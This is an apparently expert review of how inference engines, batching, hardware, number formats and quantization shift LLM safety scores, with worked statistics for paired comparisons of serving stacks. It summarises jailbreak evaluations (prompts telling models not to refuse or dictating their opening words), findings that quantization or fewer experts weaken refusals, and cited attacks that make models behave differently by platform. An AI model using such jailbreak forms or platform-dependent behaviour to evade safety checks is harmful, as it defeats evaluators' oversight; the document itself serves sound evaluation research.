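Study D tested the cause directly. Kadadekar took 55 rows from Study A whose scores had changed with the batch condition and reran them on an H100, first with standard vLLM and then with its batch-invariant mode. The prompts, weights, GPU and engine version were the same both times.

| Mode | Rows | Changed labels | Changed texts |
|---|---|---|---|
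| Standard vLLM | 55 | 22 | 25 |
| Batch-invariant vLLM | 55 | 0 | 0 |

Chance is not a plausible explanation for 22 changes against none. Since only the kernels differed, the result is good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes. It also rules out explanations such as a server that mixed up its answers or a scorer that labeled identical text differently, because either fault should have persisted after the kernel switch.

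The 22 out of 55 figure does not measure how common such changes are, because Kadadekar chose these rows for having already changed labels once. A high rate among rows selected this way would help confirm the cause of the changes, but it would not show how often they occur across all prompts. To measure frequency, Kadadekar would have had to run the full set of prompts, or a random sample of it, in both modes.

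Even among the 55 selected rows, 30 gave the same text in both batch conditions on standard vLLM. Of the 22 labels that changed, 15 changed in the same direction as before. A prompt that is borderline on one stack may not be borderline on another, so a list of fragile prompts from one server is of limited use elsewhere.

Study D also counts changed labels rather than confirmed changes in behaviour. The reviewer in Study A accepted only 17 flips in total, so some of the 22 are probably refusals that the scorer mislabelled because their wording changed. The arithmetic also caused those wording changes, but they are not safety failures. The result applies to one version of vLLM, one type of GPU and three small models.

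### Larger models

There appears to be no replication of Kadadekar's studies, and no test on larger models that compares refusals with and without batch-invariant kernels. The closest evidence comes from Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues. To measure how much their results varied by chance, they ran nine unmodified mixture-of-experts models in vLLM with greedy decoding, then reran them with the prompts in a different order. Each model received 472 harmful requests in three forms: plain, with an instruction not to refuse, and with an instruction that dictated the opening words of the answer. The table shows how many answers changed from safe to harmful and from harmful to safe in the first rerun, according to an automatic classifier, and the total as a share of the 472.

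| Model | Parameters (billions) | Plain | Told not to refuse | Opening dictated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 6.9 | 3 / 5 (1.7%) | 9 / 12 (4.4%) | 27 / 17 (9.3%) |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 | 4 / 5 (1.9%) | 9 / 11 (4.2%) | 17 / 15 (6.8%) |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 | 4 / 8 (2.5%) | 17 / 19 (7.6%) | 24 / 25 (10.4%) |
| Moonlight-16B | 16.0 | 6 / 12 (3.8%) | 3 / 5 (1.7%) | 9 / 5 (3.0%) |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16.4 | 9 / 12 (4.4%) | 3 / 20 (4.9%) | 6 / 7 (2.8%) |
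| Ling-lite-1.5 | 16.8 | 10 / 3 (2.8%) | 14 / 10 (5.1%) | 16 / 17 (7.0%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 | 0 / 3 (0.6%) | 12 / 4 (3.4%) | 0 / 0 (0%) |
| Qwen3-30B | 30.5 | 1 / 1 (0.4%) | 5 / 3 (1.7%) | 6 / 6 (2.5%) |
| Qwen2-57B | 57.4 | 0 / 0 (0%) | 4 / 7 (2.3%) | 16 / 13 (6.1%) |

Most of these rates are well above Kadadekar's 0.16%, but the tests differ. The jailbreaks bring many prompts close to the boundary between refusal and compliance. When a model refused almost everything, as GPT-OSS-20B did when the prompt dictated how its answer began, there was little room for answers to change. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also ran the models in BF16, and their classifier counts many partial answers as harmful. When two people checked the 20 relabelled answers from Qwen1.5-MoE under the instruction not to refuse, each confirmed only 8. That would be 1.7% of the 472 prompts, still about ten times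 Kadadekar's corrected figure.

The overall scores moved much less than the individual labels. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues made four reruns of each form for seven of the models, or 84 comparisons. Up to 12.5% of the labels changed in a single comparison, but the attack success rate never moved by more than 2.75 percentage points. Labels flipped nearly equally often in each direction. Qwen1.5-MoE had 42 flips each way over four reruns with the instruction not to refuse, and OLMoE had 39 and 38. These flips show no sign of the lean towards unsafe answers in Kadadekar's Study C.

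Refusals with a less probable first token were more likely to flip between ordinary reruns, as with the reduced experts, but the link was weaker. One reason may be that rounding usually changes the text later in the response. Two runs of Qwen1.5-MoE typically first differed at around token 36, when a refusal is normally well under way.

These reruns do not isolate batching, because reordering the prompts also affects chunked prefill and prefix caching. Running the same prompts in batch-invariant mode would show whether the flips come from the arithmetic, as they did in Study D, and how often they occur on an unselected set.

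Larsen provides some evidence on models without experts. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the 876 prompts five times at temperature 0, with a different random seed each time. The seed has no effect on greedy decoding, yet between 4.9% and 12.0% of the prompts received more than one label. Five runs give a label more chances to change than two, and moving from refusal to partial compliance counts as a change. The judge model also caused some of the variation, accounting for at least 9 of the 81 prompts with inconsistent labels for Qwen 2.5 7B. Larsen did not control the batches, so the share caused by batching is unknown.

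## Safety scores across inference engines and hardware

Switching to another inference engine changes more than batching does, because the new engine has its own kernels for most operations and often its own rules for preparing the prompt and choosing the next token. A setting that the engine applies without notice can affect the safety score much more than rounding does, though an evaluator might blame rounding for the change.

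### Five engines and a reference library

In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr measured how the inference engine affects benchmark results. They ran five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face Transformers as the reference. The benchmarks covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), graduate-level science (GPQA), factual questions and programming.

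The researchers kept everything else as constant as they could. All models ran in FP16 on one H100 with greedy decoding, one prompt at a time. The researchers formatted the prompts themselves so that the engines would not apply different chat templates. They ran each configuration with 12 random seeds, and all 12 runs usually gave exactly the same score, except on the factual questions, which a language model graded. Rerunning a test on one engine would therefore not reveal that another engine gives a different result.

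The table shows results, in percent, for the two models that they also tested on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests.

| Engine | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GPQA | Llama, attack success | DeepSeek, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 84.23 | 78.47 | 33.33 | 2.0 | 48.9 |
| llama.cpp | 84.15 | 78.24 | 31.82 | 2.0 | 48.2 |
| LMDeploy | 84.53 | 73.54 | 35.86 | 2.0 | 47.3 |
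| Ollama | 74.30 | 61.87 | 27.27 | 2.0 | 42.9 |
| SGLang | 84.23 | 78.24 | 31.31 | 2.0 | 47.1 |
| vLLM | 83.85 | 78.32 | 33.84 | 2.0 | 51.8 |
| Highest minus lowest | 10.2 | 16.6 | 8.6 | 0 | 8.9 |

DeepSeek's GSM8K score varied by 16.6 points, the largest spread in the study, while Qwen3 4B's varied by only 0.4 points. DeepSeek gave different final answers under Ollama and Transformers on 27.4% of the questions, or about 361 of 1,319, but its number of correct answers differed by only 219. The other 140 or so disagreements either offset each other in the score or were between two wrong answers.

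### Hidden defaults

Most of the largest gaps come from two settings unrelated to rounding. The first is whether the engine adds a start token, which marks the beginning of the text. Ollama adds one to every prompt for models that use it, and LMDeploy does so for DeepSeek. The researchers had already formatted the prompts, so the models probably received two start tokens.

The second setting is a repetition penalty of 1.1, which Ollama applies by default. In the usual implementation, the engine divides the logit of any recently used token by 1.1 if it is positive. A logit of 20 drops to about 18.2. FP16 numbers of that size are about 0.016 apart, so the penalty moves the logit by more than 100 rounding steps. A solution to a mathematics problem has to repeat numbers and variable names, and the penalty makes those tokens less likely.

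Pape and colleagues changed one setting at a time and recorded how many points each change added or removed. The changes in the first three rows correct a hidden default. The others alter the arithmetic or how the engine breaks ties.

| Change | Llama, GSM8K | DeepSeek, GSM8K | Llama, GPQA | DeepSeek, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama, no added start token | +8.34 | +7.35 | +4.55 | +2.02 |
| Ollama, no repetition penalty | +1.67 | +11.67 | +2.02 | +1.52 |
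| LMDeploy, no added start token | – | +4.70 | – | 0 |
| Ollama, no prefix caching | −1.06 | −0.47 | +1.01 | +3.54 |
| llama.cpp, no prefix caching | −0.07 | +0.46 | −0.51 | −0.51 |
| SGLang, no prefix caching | −0.38 | +0.30 | +0.51 | −0.50 |
| vLLM, no prefix caching | +0.46 | 0 | 0 | +0.50 |
| SGLang, no CUDA graphs | 0 | 0 | +1.52 | 0 |
| vLLM, no CUDA graphs | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.51 | −1.52 |
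| LMDeploy, fixed tie-breaking | −0.45 | +0.06 | 0 | −3.54 |

(For Llama on SGLang without prefix caching, the paper prints −0.48, but the two scores it gives differ by 0.38.)

For Llama on GSM8K, Ollama's two corrections add up to 10.0 points, about the same as its gap to Transformers. For DeepSeek they add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so the two effects probably overlap. Removing LMDeploy's start token brings DeepSeek's score on LMDeploy to 78.24%, the same as on llama.cpp and SGLang. With that correction, and excluding Ollama, DeepSeek's scores range from 78.24% to 78.47%, a difference of three questions out of 1,319.

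The gap between engines was about as large in two further tests. DeepSeek's GSM8K scores differed by up to 17.2 points between engines on an NVIDIA L40 GPU, and by up to 16.3 points at a temperature of 0.7. Hidden defaults would produce this pattern, because Ollama adds the same token and applies the same penalty on any GPU and at any temperature. With the same engine, moving from the H100 to the L40 changed the GSM8K scores of Llama and DeepSeek by at most one point.

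### What rounding adds

Turning off prefix caching or CUDA graphs changes the order in which numbers are added, but not the prompt or the decoding rules. These changes moved GSM8K scores by about one point at most. They moved GPQA scores by up to 3.54 points, which is only seven of the test's 198 questions.

The changes had no consistent direction. Across Qwen3 4B and the two models in the table, turning off prefix caching raised six of 12 GPQA scores, lowered five and left one the same. Even where the score stayed the same, some individual answers changed. The researchers also compared the models' internal values layer by layer and found that the differences built up gradually through the model, with no single layer responsible.

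Ties between tokens are a separate cause. When two tokens have exactly the same FP16 logit, PyTorch, the library beneath Transformers, picks the one with the lower number in the vocabulary. In LMDeploy's kernel, the choice depends on the timing of several threads. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered DeepSeek's GPQA score by the same seven questions. The model happened to solve fewer problems after one tied token than after the other, so the lower score doesn't make PyTorch's choice worse.

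This also limits what GPQA can show about the hidden defaults. Removing the repetition penalty raised DeepSeek's GPQA score by 1.52 points, or three questions, and any change to the text might have raised it as much by chance. The 11.67-point difference on GSM8K, by contrast, corresponds to 154 questions.

Small shifts can still reorder models whose scores are close. On GPQA, Qwen3 4B beat DeepSeek by five questions under Transformers but lost to it by one under LMDeploy. Of the 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, this was the only one that changed the ranking.

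### The jailbreak scores

DeepSeek's attack success rate ranged from 42.9% on Ollama to 51.8% on vLLM. Pape and colleagues conclude that the choice of engine is a security variable. That is a fair description of deployment, since anyone who runs the model in Ollama also gets Ollama's defaults. But the 8.9-point difference cannot be attributed to the order of floating-point operations, because the paper does not report correcting the defaults for the jailbreak test. Its experiments with corrected defaults cover only GSM8K and GPQA.

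Ollama, the engine with both hidden defaults, gave the lowest rate. Without it, the range shrinks to 4.7 points, or about five requests. Leaving out LMDeploy as well does not change the range, because its 47.3% lies between the rates of other engines. The remaining 4.7 points could come from rounding, or from chance, since the test is so small. GPT-4o mini labelled the answers, and inconsistencies in its labels may also have contributed.

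DeepSeek's lower rate of successful attacks on Ollama may reflect weaker reasoning rather than greater safety. On Ollama, the model also solved far fewer mathematics problems, and its GPQA answers were on average over 9,000 tokens shorter than under Transformers. A model that reasons less well may produce harmful answers too muddled or incomplete to count as successful attacks. An evaluator would have to read the answers to tell whether this happened or the model refused more firmly.

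Llama's rate was 2% on every engine, including Ollama, although Ollama's defaults lowered its GSM8K score by ten points. It refused nearly every request, so few were close enough to the boundary between refusal and compliance for a small disturbance to change the outcome. A model with many borderline requests is more likely to score differently across engines, whatever causes the difference. Pape and colleagues also cite security research in which attackers deliberately made models behave differently depending on the platform that ran them.

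### Requests the model never receives

Tang and Zheng found in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model* (2026) that the engine sometimes determines the result before the model runs. They wanted to measure how reliably small models make tool calls, the structured messages a coding agent sends to read a file or run a program. The evaluator's software sends the engine a prompt and a list of tools. The engine inserts the list into the prompt, then converts the model's text into a structured call.

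Ollama rejected these requests for Phi-3 and Gemma-3 because of a setting in the models' templates. After its retries failed, the evaluation software saved a generic error message as the model's response. Counting the tool calls later would have given both models a score of 0%. When Tang and Zheng described the tools in the prompt instead, every turn that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3 produced contained a valid call.

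Given the same request, llama.cpp ran the weights that Ollama had rejected, vLLM rejected the request until the operator switched on two options, and SGLang accepted it but returned the call as ordinary text. No method of sending the tools was best for every model. Llama-3.2-3B made valid calls 82% of the time when it received the tools both ways and 44% when it received them only as text, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder 14B made valid calls 80% of the time with both and 92% with text only. Tang and Zheng decline to rank the models on these figures, which come from eight runs per model and have wide margins of error.

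They did not test safety, but the same fault could easily distort a safety score. If an evaluator counts how often an agent takes a harmful action, a rejected request looks like a refusal, and a model that never ran gets a perfect score. The opposite error is also possible. Tang and Zheng tried forcing models to write a valid tool call at every turn, which all nine local models did in eight out of eight trials. A model under that constraint can't decline in words or stop, and one of the weaker models was still going after 869 turns.

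### A precision mismatch in a commercial service

Faults can occur when two parts of one serving stack use different number formats. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded answers from its Claude models in August and September 2025. One of the bugs arose from such a mismatch.

Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs. On the TPUs, the models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 for speed. Because of this mismatch, different steps sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token could be dropped from the list of candidates. In a simplified example, one step finds that the highest probability is 0.4985, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step uses a BF16 copy of the probabilities,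 the top token's probability is rounded to 0.4980 and the token is dropped.

Anthropic discovered the fault at temperature 0 in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround. This exposed a second bug, in a fast approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so a prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It then switched to an exact method and moved more operations to FP32.

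The second bug was a compiler error rather than ordinary rounding, and the postmortem does not report whether refusals changed. Anthropic's usual checks include safety evaluations as well as benchmarks, but the company says its evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The bug did not affect customers who used Claude through other companies' platforms, so two evaluators testing the same model on the same day could have been testing different behaviour.

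### Which decisions change

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) tested whether arithmetic can change the outcome of a fairness audit, which checks whether a model treats groups of people differently. They kept the model, records, decision threshold and audit code fixed. The tasks used public data on income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission.

Each prompt described one case and asked a question with two possible answers. Zhang and Chu took the difference between the logits of the two answer words, without having the model write a response, and counted the case as selected if the difference reached the threshold. The test is more like a safety classifier labeling a message than a chatbot writing a refusal, because there is no long text in which an early difference between runs can grow.

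The tests covered 204,204 decisions for Qwen3-4B and 89,133 for Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model. The reference was FP64 for Qwen and FP32 for Mistral. The table shows how many decisions differed from the reference on an H100.

| Arithmetic | 4B model | 24B model |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0 | (reference) |
| TF32 | 41 (0.02%) | 23 (0.03%) |
| BF16 in Transformers | 586 (0.29%) | 580 (0.65%) |
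| BF16 in vLLM | 448 (0.22%) | 479 (0.54%) |
| FP8 in vLLM | 3,654 (1.79%) | 3,059 (3.43%) |

FP32 also changed none of the 4B model's decisions on an RTX 4090 or an AMD MI350X. TF32 changed 39 on the RTX 4090, almost as many as on the H100, but the overlap that Zhang and Chu report implies that only about 22 changed on both GPUs. The overlap was proportionally smaller between the two BF16 engines, although both ran on an H100. One changed 586 decisions and the other 448, but by the same calculation only about 165 changed in both. Moving between engines would therefore change the outcome for hundreds of individual cases, even though the totals are similar.

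These changes seldom affected the audit's conclusions. TF32, which changes only the arithmetic and not the model's weights, changed no verdicts in the tests Zhang and Chu specified in advance. But in an additional analysis that weighted the census records to represent the population, TF32 moved one gap between men and women from 0.04999 to 0.0501, just over the limit of 0.05.

In a clearer case, FP8 changed the audit's verdict on the 24B model. The audit compared the shares of men and women that the model classified as employed, and set a limit of 0.05 on the gap. The gap was 0.0567 in FP32, 0.0516 in vLLM with BF16, and 0.0417 in vLLM with FP8, so only the FP8 version passed. But FP8 also raised the share of all people classified as employed from 45% to 54%. When Zhang and Chu adjusted the threshold so that each version classified the same number of people as employed, the FP8 gap was 0.0541,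 which is over the limit. They conclude that the verdict depends on the configuration, not that FP8 is fairer.

At the thresholds fixed in advance, the only pass or fail verdicts that changed were ones that a different sample of people might also have changed. For the 4B model and the simpler statistical models in the study, reduced-precision configurations changed six of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included the threshold, and none of the other 43. Zhang and Chu made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive. A safety test with a fixed pass mark would probably behave similarly, with most of the risk of a changed verdict falling on models that score close to the mark.

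### How quantization compares

FP8 is a form of quantization, which stores a model's weights, and sometimes the values computed from them, with fewer bits. Two kernels that add numbers in different orders approximate the same exact result, but quantizing the weights changes that result, so even perfect arithmetic would give different logits. For example, if a 4-bit format had 16 evenly spaced levels from −0.08 to 0.08, a weight of 0.03 would be rounded to 0.0267, a change of 11%. Rounding to BF16 changes a number by at most 0.4%.

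In the fairness study, switching vLLM from BF16 to FP8 multiplied the number of changed decisions by eight for the 4B model and by six for the 24B model. The switch also raised the share of people selected, so its effect would not average out in a larger test.

Researchers disagree about how quantization affects safety. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) draw on earlier studies to argue that quantization can weaken refusals while benchmark accuracy holds up, but that a quantized model may also be as safe as the original or safer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues cite several studies in which quantization or pruning (deleting some of the weights) changed how models respond to jailbreaks. They also cite a 2026 study by Prasad and Pal, which found that quantizing the weights was close to neutral for safety in most models.

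Both findings can be true, because quantization ranges from mild 8-bit formats to severe 4-bit ones, and a method that is harmless for most models may still damage a few. An evaluator can't infer from either finding how a particular quantized model will respond to harmful requests.

Another serving shortcut, using fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model, changes the model itself and can move its safety score much more than a rerun does. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran several such models with about two thirds of their usual experts, under a jailbreak that forbids refusing. The attack success rate of Qwen1.5-MoE rose by 18.4 points, from 46.6% to 65.0%, while reruns of unmodified models differed by at most 2.75 points. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by less than two points, so an accuracy check would have missed most of the loss in safety. Two of the other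 models became safer with fewer experts.

An evaluator can also quantize a model without intending to. The models Tang and Zheng downloaded through Ollama were in a 4-bit format by default, while Pape and colleagues loaded FP16 versions into every engine. A comparison between Ollama's default download and a BF16 model in vLLM involves two sets of weights as well as two engines with different hidden defaults.

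## How to test whether two serving stacks give the same safety result

A useful test of two serving stacks changes only the stack and compares the results for each prompt. *The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends publishing a score for every prompt so that others can run paired tests.

### A paired comparison

1. Load the same weights in the same number format on both stacks. If one engine needs a converted file, check that the conversion didn't quantize the model.
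2. Compare the token numbers that each engine feeds to the model, not just the prompt text. Ollama added its extra start token even with its "raw" option switched on and the prompt already formatted.
3. Set the temperature, penalties, length limit and stop tokens explicitly on both stacks.
4. Run the same prompts on both stacks, including harmless ones, and log the batches that each scheduler forms.
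5. Run the whole list again on each stack.
6. Save every answer in full, along with any error messages.
7. Score all the saved answers with one frozen scorer.
8. Read every pair of answers whose labels differ, without knowing which stack produced which.

The right batch size depends on what is being tested. *The Silent Hyperparameter* used one prompt at a time in its main tests to isolate the engine's effect. Kadadekar recommends the batch size that the deployed server will use, which tests whether users get the behaviour the evaluator measured.

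The harmless prompts should include ordinary questions and requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. If the ordinary answers change as often as the refusals, the stack is changing the model's output in general. If the model also starts refusing the harmless requests, a lower attack success rate may reflect indiscriminate refusal. Harmless prompts also expose rejected requests like those Tang and Zheng found, because a rejected arithmetic question is clearly an error rather than a refusal.

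### Flips caused by the judge

A language model that judges the answers also runs on a serving stack, so it can label the same borderline answer differently in a batch of eight than in a batch of 32. If the judge's server gets busier between the first stack's run and the second's, some labels may change even where the answers are identical.

The jailbreak test in *The Silent Hyperparameter* probably contains flips of this kind. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score varied between runs on the same engine, with a reported spread of 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points. Its GSM8K score, which needs no AI judge, did not vary, so the most likely source is the labels from the jailbreak test's judge, GPT-4o mini.

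Saved answers let an evaluator separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the judge. Suppose stacks A and B each ran their own copy of the judge, and 20 of 1,000 labels differed. The evaluator first gives stack A's answers to both judges, which disagree on 10 of them. Both judges read the same text, so the judges caused all 10 differences. The evaluator then gives both stacks' answers to stack B's judge, and the two answers get different labels on 12 prompts. The same judge labeled both sets, so the answers caused all 12 differences. The counts add up to 22, not 20, because on one prompt the change of answer and the change of judge each flipped the label, which cancelled out.

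An evaluator freezes a judge by fixing its weights, instructions and engine version, and by running it on one answer at a time or with batch-invariant kernels. Labelling each distinct answer to a prompt only once guarantees that identical texts get identical labels. An evaluator can't freeze a commercial judge behind an API, because the provider controls the judge's serving stack. The next best option is to rescore all saved answers in one session, with the two stacks' answers mixed in random order.

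A frozen judge makes the same mistakes every time. If it always labels a certain wording of a refusal as compliance, a stack that produces this wording more often will look less safe. This is why someone has to read the changed answers, and why Kadadekar's reviewer accepted only 17 of 63 apparent flips. Kadadekar also removed some false flips by standardising Unicode characters. For example, a scorer that searches for "can't" with a straight apostrophe can miss the same word with a curly one. The reviewer should also read a sample of the pairs whose labels agree, since the scorer may have missed a real change.

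### Reruns on the same stack

The reruns show how many labels change when the stack stays the same. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) measured this for accuracy by running Llama 3.1 8B in BF16 on 25,282 benchmark questions, using vLLM at temperature 0 on eight H100 GPUs. Repeating the same command changed 1.31% of the results from right to wrong or wrong to right. Using one GPU instead of eight changed 2.40%. The table gives the changes for four of the six benchmarks.

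| Benchmark | Questions | Same command again | One GPU instead of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 5,000 | 6.56% | 6.76% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 0.55% | 6.65% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 12,032 | 0% | 1.25% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 5,761 | 0% | 1.23% |

On MATH, rerunning the same configuration changed nearly as many results as changing the number of GPUs did. Without the rerun, an evaluator would have blamed the number of GPUs for all the changes. On the other three benchmarks, the rerun changed few results or none, so the number of GPUs probably caused most of the changes there.

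A short calculation shows what to compare. Suppose a prompt gets the label "complied" with probability p on stack A and q on stack B, and the runs are independent. Two runs on A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), two runs on B with probability 2q(1 − q), and one run on each with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Subtracting the average of the first two from the third leaves

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)².

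If the choice of stack doesn't change each prompt's outcome probabilities, results differ between the two stacks as often as they differ between reruns on the same stack. Any additional disagreement between the stacks measures how far those probabilities have shifted. For MATH, the additional disagreement is about 0.2 percentage points, assuming that results vary as much between reruns on one GPU as on eight.

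Some stacks give identical text on every rerun. Any differences between the outputs of two such stacks come from the stacks themselves, but they can still be random effects of rounding that don't favor refusal or compliance.

### Disagreement and net change

Let b be the number of prompts that the model refused on stack A but complied with on stack B, c the number that went the other way, and n the total number of prompts. Then

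disagreement rate = (b + c)/n

net change = (b − c)/n.

The net change is the difference between the two attack success rates. In 1947, the statistician Quinn McNemar showed that only the prompts with different labels matter when testing whether two such rates differ. If the stack has no overall effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test therefore gives the probability that b + c fair tosses would come out at least as lopsided as the observed flips. With k as the larger of b and c, the two-sided p-value is

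p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, i) / 2^(b + c), summed from i = k to b + c,

where C(b + c, i) is the number of ways to choose i flips out of b + c. If the formula gives more than 1, the p-value is 1. The table applies the test to two invented results on 1,000 prompts.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Flips towards compliance | 10 | 9 |
| Flips towards refusal | 10 | 1 |
| Disagreement rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
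| Net change in percentage points | 0 | +0.8 |
| Two-sided p-value | 1 | 0.02 |
| Approximate 95% interval for the net change | −0.9 to +0.9 | +0.2 to +1.4 |

In the second case, ten tosses can come out in 1,024 ways. One has ten heads, ten have nine heads, and another 11 have nine or ten tails, so p = 22/1,024 ≈ 0.02. This is reasonable evidence that stack B makes the model more compliant, even though only half as many labels changed as in the first case.

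An evaluator who looked only at the totals would miss this effect. Suppose the attack success rate rose from 10.0% to 10.8%. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 1,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.4 points, which makes a rise of 0.8 unremarkable. Pairing the prompts reduces it to 0.3 points, because the 990 prompts with matching labels add no uncertainty about the difference. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out how to analyse language model evaluations as experiments. Kübler and colleagues credit that paper with the warning that separate error bars overstate the uncertainty of a difference. They derive the paired standard error, which also gives the intervals in the table:

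standard error = √[((b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²) / n].

Their measurements show both patterns on a larger scale. A version of Llama 3.1 8B with FP8 weights lost 1,095 correct answers and gained 1,106, so 8.7% of the results changed with almost no effect on accuracy. When attention keys and values were stored in FP8 and attention was computed in FP8, the model lost 1,241 correct answers and gained 1,042. A similar share of results changed (9.0%), but accuracy fell by 0.8 points (p ≈ 0.00002).

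Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided test because they look only for losses of accuracy. A safety evaluator should use the two-sided test unless the direction was fixed before the run. They also regard balanced flips as harmless noise, which is reasonable for accuracy but less so for safety. With ten flips in each direction, for example, the model gives ten harmful answers on one stack that it withheld on the other. An evaluator should therefore report the disagreement rate and the number of flips in each direction, as well as the p-value.

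The test assumes that the prompts are independent. Jailbreak sets often violate this by wrapping one harmful request in several templates, whose results may all flip together. According to *evalci* (2026), standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated measurements of the same item. If they triple, 900 prompts provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. The simplest remedy is to choose one template per request at random before running the test.

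Pooling several test sets can hide a change that affects only one of them. An 8-bit-weight version of Llama, which Kübler and colleagues call w8a16, lost 17 correct answers on GPQA and gained four. Across all six benchmarks, it lost 577 and gained 549, and the pooled p-value was 0.21. A second test, which uses the benchmark with the most uneven losses and gains and corrects for choosing it from six, gave a p-value of 0.014. A safety evaluator could use the second test by treating each type of jailbreak as a separate benchmark.

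### How many prompts the test needs

If a fraction r of prompts flip, the probability of seeing at least one flip in n independent prompts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, this reaches 95% when

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0016) ≈ 1,870.

A test of 100 prompts would show a flip only about 15% of the time.

If no labels change between two stacks across n prompts, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of label changes is about 3/n, because a rate that high would produce no changes only about 5% of the time. The limit is 0.3% for 1,000 prompts and 3% for 100. In the jailbreak test in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.0% on every engine. Even if every label also matched between two engines, 100 prompts couldn't rule out a disagreement rate of almost 3%.

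Showing that flips tend to go one way takes more data. Five flips that all go the same way give a two-sided p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03, so a result needs at least six flips to be significant at the 5% level. If 0.16% of prompts flip, getting six flips takes about 3,750 prompts on average.

When flips are more common, the formula that Kübler and colleagues give for the test's power leads to a rough sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting a net change δ with a two-sided 5% test,

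n ≈ 7.85 × (disagreement rate) / δ².

Detecting a change of one percentage point takes about 1,600 prompts if 2% of the labels differ between the stacks, and about 7,900 if 10% do. More disagreement makes the same change harder to detect, because labels that flip in opposite directions cancel out but still add noise.

Prompts that never flip use compute without helping the test, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing them. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro at a temperature of 0.3 and dropped the questions whose result never varied. This cut the set by over 40% but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 questions that flipped when attention ran in FP8. A safety evaluator could select borderline requests the same way, but the two stacks would disagree much more often on the selected prompts than on the full set. The selection could also miss prompts that are borderline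 only on the second stack.

### Six stacks and a coin

Comparing more than two stacks makes a large gap more likely to appear by chance. As a hypothetical example, suppose six equally safe stacks each run the same 100 harmful prompts. On 70 prompts, the model behaves the same on every stack. On the other 30, it is so close to the boundary between a safe and an unsafe label that rounding makes either label equally likely, independently on each stack.

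Each stack's score then has a standard deviation of √(30 × ½ × ½) ≈ 2.7 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest of six independent draws from a normal distribution is 2.53 standard deviations, or about 7 points here. A gap of 8.9 points or more would occur roughly one time in five.

DeepSeek's jailbreak scores in *The Silent Hyperparameter* spanned 8.9 points across inference engines. The paper doesn't state how many prompts it used, but if it ran JailbreakBench's standard 100, the gap alone is not strong evidence that any engine makes the model safer or less safe. Averaging over 12 runs wouldn't help much, because an engine that generates the same text every run also gets the same result on each prompt.

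Thirty borderline prompts out of 100 may be unrealistically many. If their labels were coin tosses, any two stacks would disagree on about 15 of the 100 labels, but at most 12.5% of labels changed when Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues reran mixture-of-experts models. With 12 borderline prompts, two stacks would disagree on about 6 labels, and the expected gap across six stacks would be 4.4 points. The per-prompt labels would settle whether 30 is realistic, since they show how often each pair of engines disagreed and in which direction.

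Six stacks form 15 pairs, and testing only the most extreme pair makes chance differences look significant. One way to avoid this is Cochran's Q, which extends McNemar's test to several conditions. Kadadekar used both tests. Another option is to test each pair and correct for the number of pairs. When *evalci* applied such a correction to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

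### Showing that two stacks are equivalent

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two stacks give the same safety result, because a test with few prompts can miss a large difference. Kadadekar's study of other users' requests could have missed an increase in attack success from 5% to 9%, because its detection limit was 4.7 percentage points.

To show equivalence, the evaluator first sets a margin, the largest acceptable net change, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The standard method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for the net change and check that it lies entirely within the margin on both sides. A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

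In the first invented case, with ten flips each way, the 90% interval runs from −0.7 to +0.7 points, so the two stacks are equivalent within one point but not within half a point. In the second case, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.3 points. Those stacks differ significantly but are equivalent within two points. Whether a significant difference is too small to matter depends on the margin.

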